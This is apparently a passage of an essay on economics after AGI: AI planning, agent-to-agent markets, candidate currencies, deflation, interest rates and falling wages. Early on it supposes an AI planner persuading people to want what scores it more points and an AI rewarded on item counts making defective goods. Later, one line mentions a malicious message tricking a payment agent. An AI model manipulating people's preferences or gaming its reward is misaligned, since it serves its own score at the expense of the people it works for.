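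An AI planner might avoid the problem of people misstating what they want by watching them instead of asking. If it knew everyone well enough, it might not need ratings or points. But this would require far more surveillance than a shop needs, and people who understood the system could still change their behavior to mislead it.

Another risk is that the planner changes what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. In the example, lamps need half as much electricity as bicycles, so a planner that scored itself in points could raise its score by persuading people to want lamps.

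Even an honest planner with good information would have to weigh one person's wants against another's. Calculation alone can't determine how much weight each person should get, and whoever controls the planner would choose. Markets also weight people's wants, giving more weight to people with more money. Shalizi thinks markets are best at signaling what people want when everyone has roughly the same amount to spend.

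### Reasons to act on the plan

Mises thought that state managers would never run a factory as well as the managers of large companies, who own shares or hope to. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners, gives this less weight. Soviet managers who did well could win promotion or a move to Moscow, while those who failed could expect demotion, a transfer to the provinces or, under Stalin, sometimes death. These incentives were strong but sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. A manager judged by the number of items produced did better to make ten million defective ones than 9,999,999 excellent ones. The review treats this as a secondary problem and the misallocation of goods between factories as the main one.

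Robots don't need wages or housing, so an AI planner would not have to motivate a workforce. But it could still repeat the mistake of producing defective goods. Engineers train AI systems on things they can measure, and a system rewarded for the number of items it makes may learn to make bad ones. This problem disappears only if the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers or users intend.

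An AI planner would also have to get the land and the mines from their owners. It could buy them only if it had something the owners wanted in return, or seize them only if an army or police force obeyed it.

### War Communism

Soviet Russia came closest to abolishing money on purpose, during War Communism (1918–1921). The Bolshevik government nationalised industry, banned most private trade and sent armed detachments to take grain from peasants. It also printed so many roubles that they lost nearly all their value, and by 1920 factories paid most wages in food and other goods. Some Bolsheviks welcomed this as the beginning of an economy without money. The government stopped charging for many rations and services, and Soviet economists tried to design a unit of labour to replace the rouble in accounts.

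By 1921 large-scale industry was producing about a fifth of what it had in 1913. Annual coal output had fallen from about 29 million tonnes to 9 million, and steel from more than 4 million tonnes to about 0.2 million. Farms produced about 60 percent as much as before, and a famine that began that year killed millions of people. In March 1921 the government replaced grain seizures with a tax, and soon allowed private trade again. It introduced a new currency, partly backed by gold, in 1922.

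Nobody can tell from these figures how much damage the attack on money did. Russia had just fought a world war and was fighting a civil war under blockade, and for part of the time the government did not control its main sources of coal and oil. The government printed money largely to pay for the war, and the theory that this was a step towards communism came partly afterwards.

The episode also provides little evidence about a capable AI planner, because Soviet Russia had no capable planner of any kind. Its agencies worked without computers or reliable statistics, and often gave contradictory orders. They removed money before they had anything to replace it.

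How people responded is better evidence. Peasants sowed less because the state would take any surplus. Townspeople bought grain from illegal traders, who carried it into the cities in sacks and may have supplied about half of the grain eaten there. Robot farms would not sow less in response to requisitioning, but people whose rations didn't suit them would probably still trade, unless an AI planner matched rations to tastes very well or policed the swaps.

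### AI agents that trade

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect not a single planner but many AI agents trading with each other, faster than people can follow. In one of their examples, a robot offers to pay a second robot, which is closer to a task, to do it instead. The second robot pays a third system for information about whether the offer is fair. In another example, two AI assistants try to book the same holiday home for their owners. One lets the other have it in return for a payment, then spends the money on something its own owner cares about more.

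Ronald Coase proposed in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find a seller, agree on terms and make sure the seller keeps to them, and it is often cheaper to hire employees and tell them what to do. Herbert Simon later imagined a Martian viewing Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. As Shalizi recounts, the Martian would see mostly green, in the United States as well as in the Soviet Union. Peyman Shahidi and co-authors argue that AI agents will greatly reduce the costs of using markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) summarizes research of this kind as finding that AI can lower the cost of learning what people want, checking who they are and enforcing contracts, though the resulting markets will not necessarily make people better off.

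Cheaper transactions would lead to more market transactions between firms. But AI also makes large organisations cheaper to run, since a chief executive could supervise a million agents that report everything. If the cost of managing falls faster than the cost of trading, firms will grow, and a firm that grew large enough would be a planned economy. We can't tell from Coase's argument alone which will happen.

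Trading takes less computation than central planning. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that traders who deal in pairs can come close to a set of market-clearing prices in a number of steps that grows as n², where n is the size of the problem, compared with n^3.5 for the central plan. If the problem becomes a thousand times larger, trading takes a million times as long and planning about 30 billion times as long. The outcome of trading depends on who meets whom first, so it may be worse than a good plan. A sensible AI planner might still divide its work among many agents and let them trade, and it would then be hard to say whether the economy was planned.

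Tomašev and colleagues also see dangers. Automated trading is thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and agents that traded everything might spread such a crash to the wider economy. To limit this risk, they consider partly separate markets for agents, possibly with their own currency. They also cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so people who could afford the best agents might gain in every transaction.

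### When markets among agents serve people

The usual theoretical case for markets is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under its assumptions, no rearrangement of what a competitive market produces could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. If a rearrangement did make somebody better off without hurting anyone else, that person's new bundle of goods must cost more at market prices than the old one, or the person would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than before, so the new bundles together cost more than the old ones. But competing firms already produce the most valuable output they can, which makes the rearrangement impossible. The theorem can hold even if one person owns almost everything, so it doesn't show that the outcome is fair.

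Perrier restates the theorem for an economy with AI agents and finds that the proof still works if seven conditions hold. One condition, which the original theorem also assumes, is that people always want a little more of something. Someone who had enough of everything might keep goods that others could use and refuse to sell them at any price.

Another condition is that agents choose what their owners would have chosen, or that the market accounts for the difference. Perrier gives a limit on the owner's loss when this condition fails. If an agent's score for every affordable bundle is within 3 points of the bundle's true value to the owner, the owner loses at most 6 points, because the agent may have overrated its choice by 3 and underrated the best bundle by 3. If an agent badly misjudges its owner's interests, the limit is too high to offer much reassurance.

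The guarantee also fails if a company's AI changes what customers want and nobody charges the company for doing so. Its products may be cheap and sell out every day while its customers become worse off. The guarantee fails again if buyers can't tell real goods from fakes. When AI can forge a certificate perfectly, both sell at the same price, and honest sellers have little reason to pay extra for quality. Perrier suggests audits, taxes and legal liability as remedies, which all require an institution outside the market that can check what the agents are doing.

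## What would serve as money, and who would keep its value stable

If people and AI agents keep trading after AGI, they will need something to pay with, and it may not be the dollar. Whatever they use will need to hold a fairly steady value while machines change the cost of almost everything else.

### Why people accept money that has no other use

People accept banknotes largely because others do, and that trust could collapse. If everyone knew that shops would refuse dollars from January 1, 2040, nobody would want to be left holding dollars on December 31, so nobody would accept them on December 30, and so on back to the present. Taxes help to prevent this, because anyone who owes the government dollars needs to get some. A government that taxed mainly wages would need to tax something else as wages shrank to keep up this demand for dollars.

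*The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (Kocherlakota, 1998) explains money as a substitute for a record of past gifts. Suppose John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. The paper treats these trades as gifts. John gives Paul apples, George gives John bananas, and the money only shows George that John has already done his part. If everyone could see a complete record of past gifts, George could check that instead. Each person would have an imaginary balance that rose when they gave and fell when they received.

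Kocherlakota showed that in three standard models of money, people with such a record could reach any outcome they could reach with money, without adding courts or contracts. George gives John the bananas because refusing would lower his own chance of receiving gifts later. Kocherlakota concluded that money is a form of memory.

### Whether a perfect ledger would replace money

A shared record of who did what could replace money among AI agents only if the agents had identities they couldn't discard or fake. Agents could keep such a record far better than people can, but an agent can open a new account whenever its old one has a bad history, and its owner can run thousands of copies. Public blockchains record every payment, but they don't show whether one company controls both the buyer and the seller.

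Some people would also prefer money to a perfect record, because a banknote carries no record of what its owner has bought. Kocherlakota gives the example of someone with a genetic risk of heart disease. An insurer that could see all of that person's medical purchases might work out the risk and refuse to insure them.

Even a perfect ledger would work much like money, just as an AI planner's points would. If John's balance rises by 3 when he gives someone apples and falls by 2 when he receives bananas, then apples and bananas have prices. Somebody would also have to set newcomers' starting balances, which is much like deciding how much money to create.

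*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast interview with the economist, discusses a more radical possibility, an economy described by Fischer Black in which nobody needs dollars to pay or to set prices. A shopper pays for groceries with a small slice of an index fund or whatever else is in the account, and the shop instantly exchanges it for what it wants to hold. AI agents could make such exchanges cheap, but people may still want a familiar unit for prices and debts. Investors can already buy US government bonds that protect them from inflation, yet the market for ordinary dollar bonds is much larger.

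### The candidates

| Money | What stands behind it | What could destroy its value | Who enforces a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| State currency | Taxes and the state's authority | The state issues too much | Courts and police |
| Dollar stablecoin | The issuer's reserves | Reserves fail, or the dollar loses value | The issuer and the courts above it |
| Bitcoin | A software limit on supply | Demand collapses | Nobody, beyond the network's own rules |
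| Metal-backed token | Metal in a vault | The metal becomes cheap, or the vault won't hand it over | The vault and local courts |
| Compute-linked token | Reserves worth a set amount of AI use | The reserves fall short, or computing becomes cheap | Software, price reporters and whoever holds the reserves |

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. In March 2023, USDC, one of the largest, fell below 90 cents after Silicon Valley Bank, which held part of its reserves, failed. It recovered once the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. A dollar stablecoin therefore does little to free its users from the state. TerraUSD, which relied on a trading scheme instead of dollar reserves, collapsed in 2022 and never recovered.

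Bitcoin doesn't depend on an issuer, and its software caps the supply at 21 million coins. But a fixed supply doesn't ensure a stable value, because demand can swing widely. A court also can't order the network to return stolen coins, though it can order a thief to hand them over.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *RSDM*, argue that AI agents trading across borders will need money that doesn't depend on any one government. They propose a certificate for metal held in a vault. The weight stated on the certificate slowly shrinks to pay for storage. If storage cost 1 percent a year, a certificate for 100 grams of silver would entitle its holder to about 60 grams after 50 years. They say that issuers who don't charge for storage over time must eventually go bankrupt or stop redeeming their tokens.

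They compare their certificate to the *jiaozi*, paper receipts that merchants in Sichuan issued about a thousand years ago in place of heavy iron coins. The merchants kept a coin for every receipt. The imperial government then took over the system, issued more receipts than it had coins for, and eventually printed so many that they lost their value. A shrinking weight wouldn't prevent this. In 1933 the US government ordered people to hand in most of their gold for $20.67 an ounce, and the next year it raised the price to $35. Robots might also mine so much metal that it became cheap.

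*ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a currency for AI agents whose value follows the price of using AI models. Computing is often an agent's largest regular expense, and the amount a dollar buys changes from month to month. A group of price reporters would publish an average of what AI companies charge, and holders could exchange each coin for reserves worth that amount. Agents could then budget in units of the computing they use. In the team's simulations and tests with a small group of agents, the amount of work agents could afford was steadier with ClawCoin than with dollars.

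A token that is stable for an agent buying computing may still be a poor way for a person to save. If AI use became 90 percent cheaper, a ClawCoin would buy the same amount of it but only a tenth as much land, assuming land prices in dollars stayed the same. ClawCoin would also fail if most price reporters were dishonest or if regulators closed the firms that held its reserves. ClawCoin is a prototype, and RSDM is only a design.

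### What AI agents pay with now

AI agents already make some payments. According to a study by Visa and the data firm Artemis, an agent that books a flight for a person can use ordinary payment cards. Cards work badly when software buys data or computing for a few cents at a time, because a fixed fee of around 30 cents could exceed the price.

A payment system called x402 handles many of these small purchases. An agent requests data from a website, the site sends back a price, and the agent signs a payment. A separate company checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's fee.

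Most of the money is in dollars. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found that x402 companies had handled about $52.7 million in nearly 199 million transactions on three blockchains since May 2025. USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar, accounted for 99.6 percent of the value. Visa and Artemis counted $15 million in about 110 million transactions, an average of 14 cents each, using data up to April 2026 and excluding payments they identified as fake or as tests.

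*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced $44.1 million in payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days and found that much of it was not AI agents shopping. About 54 percent of the value came from wallets that paid themselves or from groups that sent money around in closed loops. That left at most $20.3 million that could have been independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the team could name. Since the companies that process payments cover the network fees, someone could reproduce all 136.7 million transactions for about $356,000 in fees.

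Hodge used a different method. He removed suspicious payments and sellers with very few buyers, then estimated that AI agents made between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining $25.6 million in purchases, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The lower estimate could be too low, because his tests count an agent that keeps buying one service at the same price as an ordinary script.

These sums are too small to show what would serve as money in a world with AGI. But they give no sign that agents are moving away from the dollar. The agents' owners have to pay electricity companies, chipmakers and tax offices, which mostly want ordinary currency.

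Card payments also come with rules for disputes. If a malicious message tricks an agent into spending its owner's money, the owner, the AI company and the seller might each blame the others. Visa says nobody has yet settled how to undo a payment that has passed through a chain of agents. A currency for machines would need courts or some other way to resolve such disputes.

### How fast prices could fall

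If the dollar survives, somebody has to decide how many dollars to create. The usual starting point is the equation

M × V = P × Y

where M is the amount of money, V (velocity) is how often the average dollar changes hands in a year, P is the average price and Y is the quantity of goods and services people buy. Both sides are equal to total spending.

Suppose output grows 30 percent a year, the amount of money grows 5 percent and velocity stays constant. Prices then change by a factor of 1.05/1.30, or about 0.81, so they fall 19 percent a year. At that rate, they halve in a little over three years.

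| Annual money growth | Price change when output grows 30% |
|---|---|
| 0% | −23% |
| 5% | −19% |
| 30% | none |
| 32.6% | +2% |

The first row shows roughly what would happen if everyone used a currency with a fixed supply, as bitcoin will eventually have. The last row shows what a central bank would need to do to meet a 2 percent inflation target, which many central banks have today.

Velocity might not stay constant. When prices fall 19 percent in a year, cash gains about 24 percent in buying power, so people have a reason to hold on to it. If they spent it more slowly, prices would fall even faster.

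A central bank can create money by adding numbers to the accounts that commercial banks hold with it, and Germany's inflation of 1923 showed how fast a government can issue money if it wants to. Elon Musk nevertheless predicted significant deflation in an interview that Fortune (2025) reported, because "you simply won’t be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output. Getting people to spend new money is harder than creating it. If a central bank buys bonds from wealthy investors who leave the proceeds in their accounts, the money supply (M) rises but the rate at which money is spent (V) falls.

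### Who gains and loses when prices fall

When prices fall, repaying a fixed debt means giving up more goods. Suppose a family pays $2,000 a month on its mortgage. If prices fell 19 percent a year for five years, each payment would then buy what about $5,700 buys today.

The family might still be fine, because if money grows 5 percent a year and velocity is constant, total income in dollars also grows 5 percent a year. If the family's income grew at the same rate, it would be about 28 percent higher after five years, and the mortgage would be easier to pay. But if the family lived on a wage that fell along with the price of robots, it could lose the house even though food and clothes had become very cheap.

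This is why economists distinguish deflation caused by a collapse in spending from deflation caused by higher productivity. George Selgin has long argued that the second kind is harmless and can spread the benefits of new technology through lower prices. David Beckworth, the host of the podcast, has applied the idea to AGI. In his example, which elsiejang1 summarises in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, output grows 6 percent a year, a central bank keeps total dollar income growing at 4 percent, and prices fall about 2 percent. But lower prices help only people who have an income, so Selgin's argument is much less reassuring if wages disappear.

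Musk has also said that only AI and robotics can solve the US government's debt problem. Fortune (2026) objected that deflation would increase the debt's real value. The debt would indeed be worth more goods, but the government collects taxes in dollars. In the example with 30 percent growth, total dollar income still rises 5 percent a year, so old debt at low interest rates becomes easier to service if the government can tax enough of that income.

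New debt is a harder problem, because faster growth would raise the interest rate the government pays on it. Halperin estimates that the US government has to refinance its debt about every six years. In his standard case, growth and interest rates rise by the same amount, so refinancing becomes neither easier nor harder. His best estimates imply that rates would rise about 1.4 percentage points for every extra point of growth, which would make refinancing harder. Poorer countries might face higher world interest rates without getting much of the growth, as some Latin American countries did before their debt crises in the 1980s.

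### Whether governments would have to send people money

Musk says his cheques would be necessary as well as beneficial. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* quotes an April 2026 post in which he wrote that if machines raise output, "you must issue dollars to people". He expects this to cause no inflation because there would be so much more to buy.

The US has about $22 trillion in cash and bank deposits. If output grew 30 percent and each dollar changed hands as often as it does now, keeping prices stable would require $6.6 trillion in new money in the first year. Growing the money supply by 5 percent would provide $1.1 trillion of that, leaving $5.5 trillion, or about $16,000 per person. Commercial banks normally create most new money when they make loans, so the government could issue this much without causing inflation only if banks created less.

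But a government would not have to send people cheques. It could let prices fall, or the central bank could buy bonds. Cheques work better than bond purchases when wealthy people would save the new money and poorer people would spend it. The cheques might still be too small to live on, because their size depends on how much new money is needed to keep prices stable.

In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist considers Musk's prediction about inflation possible but naive, since output may not rise enough every year to match the payments. He argues that governments would probably have to tax wealthier people at some point to keep those people's spending down. The economist Sanjeev Sanyal disagreed with Musk more strongly, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. He said that AI will create new jobs,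 that its output won't outrun money and demand, and that Musk's plan would bankrupt any government. Sanyal may be right about new jobs for today's AI, but AGI could do those jobs too. A government that issues its own currency can't run out of it, but the currency loses value if the government issues too much.

### Interest rates when machines build machines

Central banks today mostly control inflation by setting interest rates. They compare these with the neutral real rate, r*, which is the real interest rate that keeps people employed without pushing inflation up or down. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England in June, gave a simple formula for an economy that machines run:

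r* = A − δ

Here A is how much new output a unit of machinery produces in a year, and δ (delta) is the fraction of machinery that wears out. If 100 robots can build 40 more in a year while 10 break down, r* is 30 percent. Owners wouldn't lend their robots at a lower rate, because they could earn 30 percent by keeping them, and borrowers wouldn't pay a higher rate, because the robots wouldn't earn enough to cover it.

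The rate stays at 30 percent however many robots there are, as long as each new one is as productive as the last. If the robots ran short of copper, land or energy, A would fall, which would lower r*.

If r* were 30 percent and inflation were 2 percent, a central bank would need to set its interest rate at nearly 33 percent. If it kept the rate at 4 percent, almost everyone would want to borrow to build robots, and the new spending would push up prices.

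High real rates also make deflation easier to manage. If r* is 30 percent and prices fall 19 percent a year, the matching interest rate in dollars is 1.30 × 0.81 − 1, or about 5 percent. If r* is 10 percent, the matching rate is about minus 11 percent. A central bank can't easily set a rate that low, because people would rather hold cash than lend at a large loss. Lending and spending would then be too low.

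Korinek expects machine-made goods to keep getting cheaper if AI is aligned, while work that needs a "human touch" remains the bottleneck. A 30 percent return measured in robots could then be much smaller when measured in human work. If the price of a robot, measured in hours of human nursing, fell 20 percent a year, someone who lent 100 robots for a year and got back 130 could buy only 4 percent more nursing.

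In Korinek's view, companies that borrow to build data centres raise r* during the transition, while workers who save more because they fear for their jobs lower it. If spending collapses mainly in industries that lay people off, he considers interest rates a blunt tool and would rely on government spending and taxes.

### Weak demand and inflation at the same time

It seems natural to assume that automation lowers prices. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show how it could instead bring unemployment and inflation together. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save much of their income because they like being wealthy. Machines do a fraction J of the tasks, and that fraction is also capital's share of income. Workers therefore spend (1 − J) × Y, and the owners' spending plus investment must make up the rest:

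J × Y = owners' spending + investment

If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, the right-hand side depends only on capital's total income, J × Y. The two sides balance at the same value of J × Y as before, so when J rises, Y has to fall. Each company gains by automating, but together they reduce their own customers' income. In the paper's numerical example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43. The economy could now produce 10 percent more in the long run, but people buy about 7 percent less than before (0.40/0.43 ≈ 0.93).

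A central bank could respond by cutting interest rates until everyone had a job again, but this might raise inflation at first. With wage W, employment L and labour's share of income 1 − J, the price level is:

P = W × L ÷ ((1 − J) × Y)

When J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, labour's share falls by 5 percent, from 0.60 to 0.57. If employment and dollar wages stay the same, prices rise unless output grows by at least about 5.3 percent. Companies need time to build the new machines, so output may grow by less than that at first. Real wages must then fall for companies to keep employing everyone. Companies find it hard to cut dollar wages, so real wages fall through higher prices. This pressure on prices fades later as the machines raise output.

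After the investment boom ends, workers' lower share of income leaves spending weak. The neutral interest rate, r*, then falls, and the central bank may reach the lower limit on interest rates before it has cut them far enough. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would make workers cheaper to hire and give them more to spend.

The example is far from AGI, because people still do 57 percent of the tasks. Employment subsidies would do little if companies had no reason to employ anyone. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and they acknowledge that faster technological growth could prevent one by raising investment and owners' spending.

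Halperin is sceptical of stories in which people stop spending because AI takes their wages. In response to a widely read essay by Citrini, which imagined output rising while workers' income almost vanished, he objects that the income has to go somewhere. Fornaro and Wolf answer that owners may want to save more than companies want to invest, in which case output falls until saving matches investment.

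Whether Fornaro and Wolf's model or Korinek's better describes AGI depends largely on whether building more machines stays worthwhile. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, machines need human workers alongside them, so each extra machine earns less than the last. In Korinek's machine economy, each extra robot is as useful as the one before, so owners can keep investing their savings. This kind of slump is therefore more likely during partial automation than after machines can do everything, unless land, energy or politics limits how many machines owners can build.

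### Whether central banks should still target inflation

Halperin thinks a strict inflation target would be a mistake in a period of rapid productivity growth. He imagines a town with 100 companies, one of which finds a cheaper way to make its product. If the central bank wants average prices to stay the same, the other 99 companies have to raise their prices a little to offset that company's cut. Changing prices takes time and money, which economists call menu costs, so it would be cheaper to let one company cut its price while the others keep theirs. In a paper whose abstract appears in Halperin (2023), he and Daniele Caratelli conclude that inflation should fall when productivity rises in part of the economy, and rise when productivity falls there. In the paper's basic version, the best policy is to keep dollar wages stable.

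In the podcast interview, Halperin treats this as roughly the same as keeping total income in dollars stable. AGI could make the two policies very different. Suppose labour's share of income fell from 60 to 30 percent while output rose 30 percent and the same number of people worked. If total income in dollars stayed the same, average pay would fall by half. To prevent that, the central bank would have to double total income in dollars, and prices would rise by about 54 percent. Workers would earn the same number of dollars as before, but their pay would buy only 65 percent as much.

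Lenzu's *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy* (2026) argues that central banks can keep their present goals but need better ways to tell a temporary downturn from a lasting change. The Bank of Canada's *AI Paradox* (2026) takes a similar view. It expects AI to lower inflation in the long run but finds the effect during the transition much less certain. Lower interest rates can help when unemployment rises because spending is weak, but if it rises because machines do the work more cheaply, lower rates may mostly finance more machines.

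AI might also weaken Halperin's case against inflation targets. Electronic labels already let shops change prices without replacing tags by hand, and AI agents could update every price in an economy at almost no cost. It would then matter much less how many companies had to change their prices. Debts would still be a problem unless borrowers and lenders agreed to adjust them when prices changed.

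## Wages, ownership and the survival of capitalism

If AGI did everyone's job and courts still protected property, people would have to live on what they owned, on whatever their work still earned, or on what others gave them. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners. AGI would probably raise the capital share, but wages don't always fall when the labour share does.

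### How more machines change the split

Owners of capital have typically received about a third of national income in rich countries and workers about two thirds, so capital income is about half of labour income. If capital per worker rises a hundredfold, the rule for relative spending multiplies that ratio by 100^((σ−1)/σ), where σ now measures how easily machines replace workers. If σ = 0.5, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.005 and capital's share of income to about 0.5 percent. If σ = 2, the ratio rises to 5 and capital's share to about 83 percent.

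The rule belongs to a standard formula for output, in which K and L are capital and labour relative to today's amounts:

Y = (⅓ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ⅔ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ = 1, this becomes K^⅓ × L^⅔. Setting K to 100 and L to 1 gives output per worker, and multiplying that by the labour share gives the wage.

| σ | Capital share | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls from 33% to 0.5% | 1.5 times today's | 2.2 times today's |
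| 1 | stays at 33% | 4.6 times today's | 4.6 times today's |
| 2 | rises to 83% | 16 times today's | 4 times today's |

With σ = 2, workers receive a much smaller share of a much larger output, and their pay quadruples. With σ = 0.5, they receive nearly all of the output, but the extra machines add little to it, so their pay only about doubles.

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, has been above 1 for centuries, so that saving by the rich keeps raising their share of income. Most economists disagree. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when owners save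 more, the return on their capital falls and wages rise. This limits how much inequality saving alone can cause. Trammell and Patel think AGI will remove that limit, because robots can be useful without human workers.

Capital's share can also rise while σ is still low. When a machine takes over a task, all the pay for that task becomes income for the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker.

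### The labour share now and in 2030

American workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labour share differently, but its figure has also fallen. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, it fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.

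AI can't explain most of this decline, which began long before AI could do much office work. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes. *The false panic over workers' declining share of income*, from the think tank ITIF, argues that much of the income that doesn't go to workers doesn't go to capitalists as people usually imagine them either. National accounts include in homeowners' income the rent they would earn if they let their homes. Rental income rose 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68 percent for wages and salaries. Rental income is still a return on property, but it goes to millions of households.

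The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios to 2030 show how AI could speed up the decline. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a labour share of 60 percent, a model setting that isn't directly comparable with the official figures, and attaches no probabilities to the scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
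| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter while output rises by a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and owners receive nearly all of the gain. Programmers and managers lose, while builders and electricians gain because the model assumes AI cannot do physical work, but AGI with capable robots could do their jobs too.

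The results also depend on how quickly companies can build data centres and other capital. If they build slowly, capital stays scarce and expensive, and the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 percent lower than without AI. If they can get as much capital as they want at today's rate of return, the average wage ends up 30 percent higher.

### What sets the wage after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy where computers can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. An economy needs more and more bottleneck work as it grows. If the amount stayed fixed, either growth would stop or the value of an extra hour would rise without limit. Producing food and energy, doing research and delivering goods are probably bottleneck work.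 An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the price of that work doesn't rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and literature, and he suspects that academic economics is also supplementary.

He shows that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even a country that is better at everything gains by trading with a less productive one. This doesn't mean that people can specialise in some bottleneck tasks and leave the others to machines, because the number of people is fixed. If only people could deliver goods, they would soon be unable to deliver everything that machines make, so it would pay to use machines for deliveries as well.

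Once this has happened, a person's wage depends on how much computing power their work saves:

wage = A × C

C is the computing power needed to copy the person's work, based on whichever of their tasks is hardest to copy. A is the value of what one more unit of computing power could produce. If it takes $40 of computing to replace an hour of a surveyor's work, the surveyor earns $40 an hour. No employer would pay more, and competition between employers prevents a lower wage. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the computing to replace them would cost, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

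In the long run, A settles at a constant. Even if computing power grew a thousandfold, the surveyor would still earn $40 an hour. Total wages are therefore capped, and labour's share of output falls towards zero as output keeps growing. Restrepo uses estimates that all human brains together perform at most about 10²⁸ operations per second, while computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴.

Yet total wages in the model are at least as high as they were before AGI. If a group of workers walled themselves off and carried on exactly as before, they would produce as much as they used to. Competitive markets already arrange work so that no such move could raise total output, so those workers must add at least as much in the wider economy as they would produce on their own, and their wages reflect what they add.

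This argument fails if the walled-off workers and the AGI economy compete for the same land or energy. The workers might then have to pay far more for land than earlier generations did. Restrepo replies that AGI would help supply more energy and usable land, and that total income from wages and land would still rise. But people who own no land could still be worse off, because that total can rise while wages fall.

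The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, so some workers could still lose a lot. Restrepo expects gradual change if computing power is scarce, because companies will automate each task only once they can spare the chips. If chips are plentiful and automation is limited by software instead, he expects abrupt change. A radiologist might earn a large premium while only people could do the last part of the job, then lose it as soon as software could do that part too.

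### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, takes scarce land as his starting point. He uses a production function with labour L (people and AGI together), capital K, land T and technology A:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^c, where a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × T^c. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of g while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by g^(a+b−1), which equals g^(−c). The wage therefore falls unless technology improves enough to compensate.

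How far wages fall depends on c, the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources. Trammell and Patel put this at about 5 percent worldwide. With c = 0.05, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital would lower wages by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would offset that. With c = 0.3, wages would fall by 75 percent, and technology would have to become four times as productive to offset the fall. The formula holds c constant, but if land and machines are gross complements, land's share of income will rise as machines multiply.

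Barnett thinks technological progress may well raise wages faster than additional machines lower them for many years. He doubts it can do so forever, because physics limits how much a given amount of matter and energy can produce. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, and the observable universe contains far fewer atoms than that. Once progress slows, adding machines will lower wages.

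In an economy without AGI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, since workers would starve and the resulting labor shortage would push wages back up. AGI removes this floor because employers could replace the missing workers with machines, which may need less energy than a person. Those machines would also compete for the land that grows people's food. Comparative advantage would guarantee people useful work, but not enough pay to buy food.

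Barnett's personal guess is that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. These estimates allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people. He doesn't expect mass starvation, because people could live on investments, public benefits or charity, provided nobody takes these away.

Restrepo and Barnett agree that the cost of having a machine do the same work would cap wages. In Restrepo's account, wages stay high because computing power is the scarce resource and human work saves some of it. In Barnett's, they fall because land or energy is scarce and a person uses more of it than a machine does. Restrepo could be right at first and Barnett later, as the supply of chips catches up with demand and good sites for solar panels fill up.

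### How ownership could become concentrated

If wages became a negligible part of income, the distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of wealth, which is much more unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

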